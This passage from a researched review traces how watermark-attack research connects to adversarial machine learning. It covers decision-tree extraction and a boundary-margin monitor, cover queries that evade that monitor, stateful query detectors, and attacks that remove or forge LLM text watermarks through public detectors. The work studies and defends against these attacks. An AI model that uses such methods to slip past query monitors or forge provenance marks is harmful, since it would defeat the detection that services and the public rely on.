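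This attack uses confidence scores, while Quiring and colleagues based their formal comparison on yes-or-no answers alone. A service could make the attack harder by withholding the scores. But the attacker still has to search along decision boundaries, as watermark attackers do, so the experiment is a reasonable test of whether boundary monitoring can be transferred from watermarking to machine learning.

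Quiring and colleagues placed a margin along the boundaries of each leaf. For each feature, they estimated how the training data were distributed within the leaf and extended the margin from the boundary to where the data became common enough. If many training examples lay close to a boundary, the margin there was narrow. This partly addresses the problem of honest users, such as borderline loan applicants, whose inputs are near a cutoff.

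The defense keeps a count for each leaf. If leaf i has received nᵢ queries, mᵢ of them inside the margin, and the tree has L leaves, the query ratio is

φ = (1/L) Σ mᵢ/nᵢ

An alarm goes off when φ exceeds 0.3, a threshold that Quiring and colleagues chose by cross-validation. If each of four leaves has received ten queries, with 2, 1, 2 and 3 of them in the margins, φ is 0.2 and the alarm does not go off. If the first leaf had received eight margin queries instead of two, φ would be 0.35 and the alarm would go off.

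Quiring and colleagues ran the experiment on five public datasets and repeated each test five times. They used half of each dataset to train the tree and set the margins, and the other half to simulate an honest user's queries. The honest queries never produced a final ratio above 0.2, while the extraction attack triggered the alarm early.

| Dataset | Examples | Features | Average leaves | Queries to copy the undefended tree | Queries before blocking | Leaves copied before blocking |
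|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 150 | 4 | 4.6 | 108 | 38 | 9% |
| Carseats | 400 | 8 | 13.2 | 871 | 148 | 20% |
| College | 777 | 17 | 18.8 | 2,216 | 244 | 10% |
| Orange Juice | 1,070 | 11 | 59.0 | 4,804 | 846 | 20% |
| Wine Quality | 1,599 | 11 | 89.4 | 9,615 | 978 | 11% |

Quiring and colleagues also tried answering at random after the alarm instead of blocking the attacker. The attack then kept finding boundaries that did not exist. When they stopped it after a million queries, it had copied no more leaves than when they blocked the attacker.

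### Hiding the attack among other queries

An attacker who knows about the margin can send cover queries, extra inputs meant to lower the ratio. If every attack query falls inside a leaf's margin, sending one cover query outside the margin per attack query lowers that leaf's ratio only to 1/2, which is still too high. Sending five per attack query lowers it to 1/6. However, the attacker has to do this in almost every leaf without knowing where the leaves are.

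Quiring and colleagues first tested an attacker who sent 40 random cover queries for each attack query. They then tested one who had obtained part of the training data and used those examples as cover. The table gives the share of leaves copied with 40 cover queries per attack query.

| Dataset | Random cover | 10% of training data known | 20% known | 30% known | 50% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
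| Iris | 100% | 76% | 91% | 94% | 100% |
| Carseats | 46% | 50% | 87% | 97% | 100% |
| College | 8% | 29% | 64% | 85% | 100% |
| Orange Juice | 48% | 46% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Wine Quality | 11% | 43% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

The 2018 paper claims that random cover queries never allow the attacker to copy the whole tree, but in the results for Iris, the attacker copied every leaf after 4,412 queries. The preprint claims only that full extraction remains impossible for larger datasets, which matches the results. The Iris tree has fewer than five leaves on average, so random inputs probably reach all of them often enough to keep the ratio down.

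Random cover queries gave the attacker no advantage against the College and Wine Quality trees. On Wine Quality, the attacker sent 37,406 queries before the defense blocked the attack, but only about 900 were attack queries, slightly fewer than without cover. In the Carseats and Orange Juice tests, random cover queries more than doubled the number of attack queries and let the attacker copy nearly half the tree.

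Leaked training data helped much more, because real examples tend to fall where honest queries are expected. An attacker with 20 percent of the data copied at least 87 percent of the leaves in four of the five trees. With only one cover query per attack query, however, even an attacker who knew half the data copied no more than 30 percent of any tree. An attacker with half the data could also train a similar tree without querying the service, so the results for 10 or 20 percent are more worrying.

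Even when cover queries succeed, the attacker has to send many more queries. Copying the Wine Quality tree takes 9,615 queries without a defense and would take about 394,000 with 40 cover queries for each attack query. The increase could matter if the service charges for each prediction or limits daily use.

### Attacks that avoid the boundary

Quiring and Rieck state that monitoring a margin, the defense that worked for decision trees, "will not work" against the substitute attack, because the attacker searches for a successful change on the substitute and not on the real detector. The attacker may use the real detector to label training images, but those images need not lie near the boundary. The final checks may come close to the boundary, but they do not require a long search there.

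Neither the 2018 paper nor the follow-up tested this attack against a margin monitor. The decision-tree experiment measured protection against attackers who have to trace boundaries on the live service. Someone who trains a substitute on widely scattered queries could obtain a useful approximation without setting off the same alarm.

Quiring and Rieck also point out that attacking a neural network differs from using one to attack a watermark. Neural networks often have weak spots that adversarial examples exploit, and another network trained on the same task may share them. But the Broken Arrows detector follows a fixed geometric rule, so fooling the substitute through one of its own weak spots doesn't affect the real watermark. The substitute has to learn something about the secret pattern before its gradients can help remove the mark. In this respect, the experiment is closer to watermark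 estimation than to ordinary evasion, although Quiring and colleagues presented it as an evasion attack.

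## How researchers used, extended or bypassed the link, 2018 to 2026

### A rival comparison with steganalysis

An early response to *Forgotten Siblings* came from Pascal Schöttle, who had written the 2014 paper on watermark defenses with Quiring and was by then at the University of Innsbruck. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018), Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues called *Forgotten Siblings* the closest publication to their own, but they thought machine learning had more to learn from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images. They treated the detection of adversarial examples as a form of steganalysis. People who hide messages in images and people who make adversarial examples both change individual pixels slightly and hope that nobody notices.

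To test the idea, Schöttle and his co-authors adapted one of the earliest methods of steganalysis, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbors. The prediction is half the sum of the four side neighbors minus a quarter of the sum of the four corner neighbors. If all eight have a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the prediction is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the error for a pixel with a brightness of 0.5 is 0.3. The detector takes a weighted average of these errors, giving smooth areas more weight, and flags the image if the result exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest result from 50,000 unaltered training images of handwritten digits.

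They then attacked two neural networks, one trained normally and one also trained on adversarial examples, using 10,000 test images for each. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that the filter caught.

| Largest change allowed per pixel | Ordinary network | Network trained on adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 52.9% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.9% |
| 0.30 | 100% | 4.7% |
| 0.40 | 100% | 84.8% |
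| 0.50 | 100% | 99.9% |

No unaltered image set off an alarm. With the second network, the filter did poorly against small changes to images, but the network usually classified those images correctly anyway. Together, they kept accuracy at 96 percent or more at every attack strength.

The attacker in this test knew everything about the network but made no attempt to fool the filter. Handwritten digits on a plain background are also an easy case, because their pixels are easier to predict from their neighbors than those in a textured photograph. The filter looks for traces of tampering in a single finished image, while the stateful defenses in the 2018 paper try to detect the attacker during the search. A system could use both, so the comparison with steganalysis supplements the one with watermarking more than it replaces it.

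### Quiring's twelve insights

In the 2021 thesis, Quiring summarized the link in twelve numbered insights, four about attacks and eight about defenses. Most restate the 2018 argument as advice. For example, developers should test classifiers against watermark attacks and watermark detectors against attacks designed for classifiers. In the last insight, Quiring again recommends stateful defenses to machine-learning researchers.

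The thesis also compares older watermark attacks with attacks on classifiers that appeared after the 2017 preprint. One of these, by Wieland Brendel and colleagues, takes a random walk along a classifier's decision boundary. Quiring points out that the snake traps in Broken Arrows might hinder this attack too. Another follows the boundary step by step, much like the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack. It finds its direction by testing a ring of points around a position on the boundary, as an older watermark attack by Ton Kalker does. Quiring also suggests that machine-learning researchers could borrow the Blind Newton attack's use of curvature.

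These matches support the 2018 argument better than the shared equations do, because they concern working methods. Researchers who attacked classifiers through yes-or-no answers arrived at much the same search procedures as watermark attackers. The similarity alone does not show whether they knew the earlier work.

Quiring ends the comparison by proposing a wider field that would also include steganography, multimedia forensics and biometrics. Quiring prefers the name "Adversarial Data Processing" to Barni and Pérez-González's "adversarial signal processing" because much of the data in machine learning is not a signal in the usual sense. The thesis describes its link between two of these communities as a first effort, and Quiring hopes for a common theory later.

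### Stateful defenses for classifiers

Machine-learning researchers did take up stateful defenses, but not through the link to watermarking. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) states that researchers had so far studied only stateless defenses against black-box adversarial examples. To the three researchers' knowledge, their system was the first to use the history of queries to detect someone creating an adversarial example. They named PRADA, a 2018 system by Mika Juuti and colleagues that detects model extraction, as the closest earlier work.

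The 2018 decision-tree experiment does not contradict this claim, because it also concerned extraction. But Quiring, Arp and Rieck had written their formula for a stateful defense to cover evasion too, and watermarking researchers had been monitoring queries to detect oracle attacks since 2005. The claim to be first therefore holds only if removing a watermark and evading a classifier count as separate problems.

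Chen and colleagues designed their system for an online service whose users need an account. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network converts each submitted image into a list of 256 numbers. Images that look alike get similar lists, even if one is slightly rotated or shifted.
2. The system stores the lists from each user's recent queries.
3. For each new query, it calculates the average distance to the 50 most similar stored queries.
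4. If the average is below a threshold, the system raises an alarm and can close the account.

The decision-tree defense counts queries near the boundary, while this one looks for queries that are close to each other. It is more like Ilaria Venturini's hashing defense for watermarks. Quiring lists it alongside Venturini's defense in the thesis and suggests that the newer method could be applied to watermarking.

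Chen and colleagues tested the defense on small color photographs, in one test combining it with a classifier hardened against adversarial examples. The most successful attack fooled the classifier on 95 percent of the images, but it averaged 19,928 queries and 391 alarms per image. This rate of one alarm per 51 queries is close to the maximum if the system clears its memory after each alarm and needs 50 stored queries for the next comparison. An attacker would have to open hundreds of accounts to produce a single image. Chen and colleagues estimated that avoiding the alarms would raise the cost of an image from about $20 to about $1,500, at the prices Google then charged for image recognition.

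Raising the threshold catches attackers whose queries are further apart but also flags more honest users. Chen and colleagues chose a threshold that would flag 0.1 percent of the training images if someone submitted them in random order. At that rate, an honest user who sends 1,000 unrelated pictures can expect about one false alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service might need a lower rate. Their test also provides little evidence about honest users who submit many edits of one picture.

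The defense can't detect an attacker who works entirely on a substitute model and submits only the finished image. Quiring and Rieck had pointed out a similar gap in boundary monitoring. Chen and colleagues used the hardened classifier against such attackers, but hardening raised the error rate on ordinary images from 7.8 to 14.6 percent. They also tested attackers who disguised their queries and found that the defense remained effective, but later adaptive attacks have defeated several defenses of this kind.

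### Neural watermarks against Broken Arrows

Interest in watermarks grew again because companies and regulators wanted a way to identify AI-generated images. Many newer schemes use one neural network to embed the mark and another to detect it. The detector is a trained classifier, so adversarial examples work against it directly. This weakens the 2018 paper's contrast between machine learning and watermarking in the white-box setting, because many neural detectors have no secret key and an attacker who has the network still needs to search for a successful change.

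In May 2026, Gesny and Giboulot compared two neural watermarking schemes, Videoseal and TrustMark, with Broken Arrows. Videoseal normally hides a 256-bit message and TrustMark a 100-bit message, so the researchers converted both into detectors that only report whether a mark is present. They marked 200 photographs of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels with each scheme, scaled every mark to a PSNR of 42 dB and aimed for one false alarm per million images. They then measured how much an attacker had to damage an image to erase the mark.

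| What the attacker has | Result |
|---|---|
| Full knowledge of the detector | Attacks erased every neural mark at close to 60 dB, but needed to go down to about 40 dB for Broken Arrows |
| Yes-or-no answers to 2,000 queries | Erasing every Broken Arrows mark cost nearly 15 dB more in image quality |
| A substitute for the detector's answers | Broken Arrows was the most secure at 35 dB or more; Videoseal was better if the attacker accepted more damage |
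| No feedback | Erasing any of the marks took the image down to 30 dB or less; Videoseal was slightly ahead of Broken Arrows |

A PSNR of 60 dB corresponds to a typical change of a quarter of a grey level per pixel, and 40 dB to about two and a half levels. An attacker with full knowledge had to change a Broken Arrows image about ten times as much as an image with a neural watermark, even though Gesny and Giboulot had also given the Broken Arrows attacker the secret key. They attribute the difference to blind spots that neural detectors acquire by learning from a limited set of images and that Broken Arrows does not have.

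The result for yes-or-no answers surprised them. They used an attack designed for classifiers, as Quiring's first insight recommends, and the Broken Arrows detector fit the attack's assumptions well. But the first boundary points the attack found were much further from the marked image than with Videoseal, and 2,000 queries were too few to make up the difference. More queries might narrow the gap.

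Gesny and Giboulot conclude that the neural schemes were much less secure without being significantly more robust. They note that their comparison ignored the long messages these schemes were designed to carry, and that they did not test cropping or rotation. The comparison also used a new key for every image. The 2018 attack on Broken Arrows relied on thousands of images with the same key, so these results do not show how well Broken Arrows would resist that attack.

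### Public detectors for AI-generated text

The oldest concern in this literature, that anyone can query the detector, has become practical. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that California requires large AI providers to offer a free public detection tool for images, video and audio.

The California rule doesn't cover text, but researchers have been studying the same problem there. In a common kind of text watermark, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and does so again at each position in the text. The language model slightly favors green words, and the detector counts them. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-word text should contain about 100 green words, and a count above about 130 would be very unlikely by chance. Real systems count tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

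A company that wants to check a confidential document for a watermark normally has to send the text to the provider that holds the key. In April 2026, Luan and colleagues proposed a system in which the company scrambles the pieces of text before sending them. The provider applies its key to the scrambled pieces and returns the results with a proof that it used the right key. The company then unscrambles the results and counts the green words itself. The system detected 99.4 percent of marked 200-token texts and raised six false alarms on a million unmarked ones, but it rarely detected the mark after another language model had paraphrased the text.

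This privacy conflicts with stateful defenses. A provider that sees only scrambled queries can't tell whether two of them concern nearly identical texts, so it can't look for patterns that reveal an attack. In tests by Luan and colleagues, someone with access to the detector but not the key could produce text that passed as marked. This worked in all 1,000 attempts against their own system, all 1,000 against one older scheme and 902 of 1,000 against another. The provider can still see how many queries an account sends and when. An honest check needs only one batch, while these forgeries took hundreds of separate requests, so limiting requests might help.

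In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They studied the green-and-red scheme and Gumbel-max, which uses the key to steer the model's random choices without changing the overall odds of each word. The table shows how often attacks that reword a whole text succeeded against single-key versions of the two schemes.

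| Scheme | Attacker's goal | No detector | Yes-or-no answer | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | Remove the mark | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
| Gumbel-max | Forge the mark | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Green and red | Remove the mark | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green and red | Forge the mark | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |

Ordinary rewording already removes most watermarks, so a public detector adds fairly little to the risk of removal. Forgery, however, almost never worked without a detector but often worked when the attacker could see detailed scores. Milis and colleagues therefore rule out publishing the scores of a complete detector.

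The low forgery rates that Milis and colleagues report for yes-or-no answers are best read as a minimum, because attackers in their study used such answers mainly to learn when they could stop. Watermark attackers have used them since the 1990s to work out the secret pattern itself, but the study did not test an attack of that kind on the yes-or-no detector.

They propose a compromise with two keys. The model picks one at random for each token, and the provider publishes a detector that knows only the first key. An attacker who uses this detector as a guide changes the public score more than the private one. The provider can check both scores and treat a large imbalance as a sign of tampering.

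The check caught most forgeries by attackers who ignored it. When attackers had detailed public scores and tried to keep the imbalance small, up to 44.7 percent of their forgeries passed. Attackers who took the check into account but got only yes-or-no answers removed marks about as successfully as those without a detector. Milis and colleagues conclude that the added risk of a public detector is real but limited, and that providers may not need to keep their detectors fully private.

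### Citations

The reference lists of these works give some indication of how the link traveled.

| Work | Cites the 2018 paper | Cites earlier watermarking research |
|---|---|---|
| Schöttle and colleagues | Yes | No, mainly steganalysis and forensics |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No |
| Quiring | Yes, as the author's own work | Yes |
| Gesny and Giboulot | No | Yes, including Broken Arrows |
| Luan and colleagues | No | Yes, including the 1998 attacks on detectors and the 2014 metadetector |
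| Milis and colleagues | No | Yes, but not the 1990s attacks on detectors |

Six works are too few to measure the paper's influence, and the two that cite it come from its first author and one of his former co-authors. Of the other four, the work by Luan and colleagues comes closest to the 2018 argument. It connects attacks on today's text detectors with the watermark attacks of the 1990s, a connection they took directly from the watermarking literature.

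One defense has moved between the fields in both directions. In 2019, Huadi Zheng and colleagues proposed protecting models against extraction by giving random answers near the decision boundary, a defense already known in watermarking. In 2026, Milis and colleagues suggested random answers near the threshold for public watermark detectors, crediting the idea to Zheng's work on machine learning, but left the defense for future research. Watermarking researchers had already found ways around it and warned about them, and Quiring had repeated the warning in 2021.
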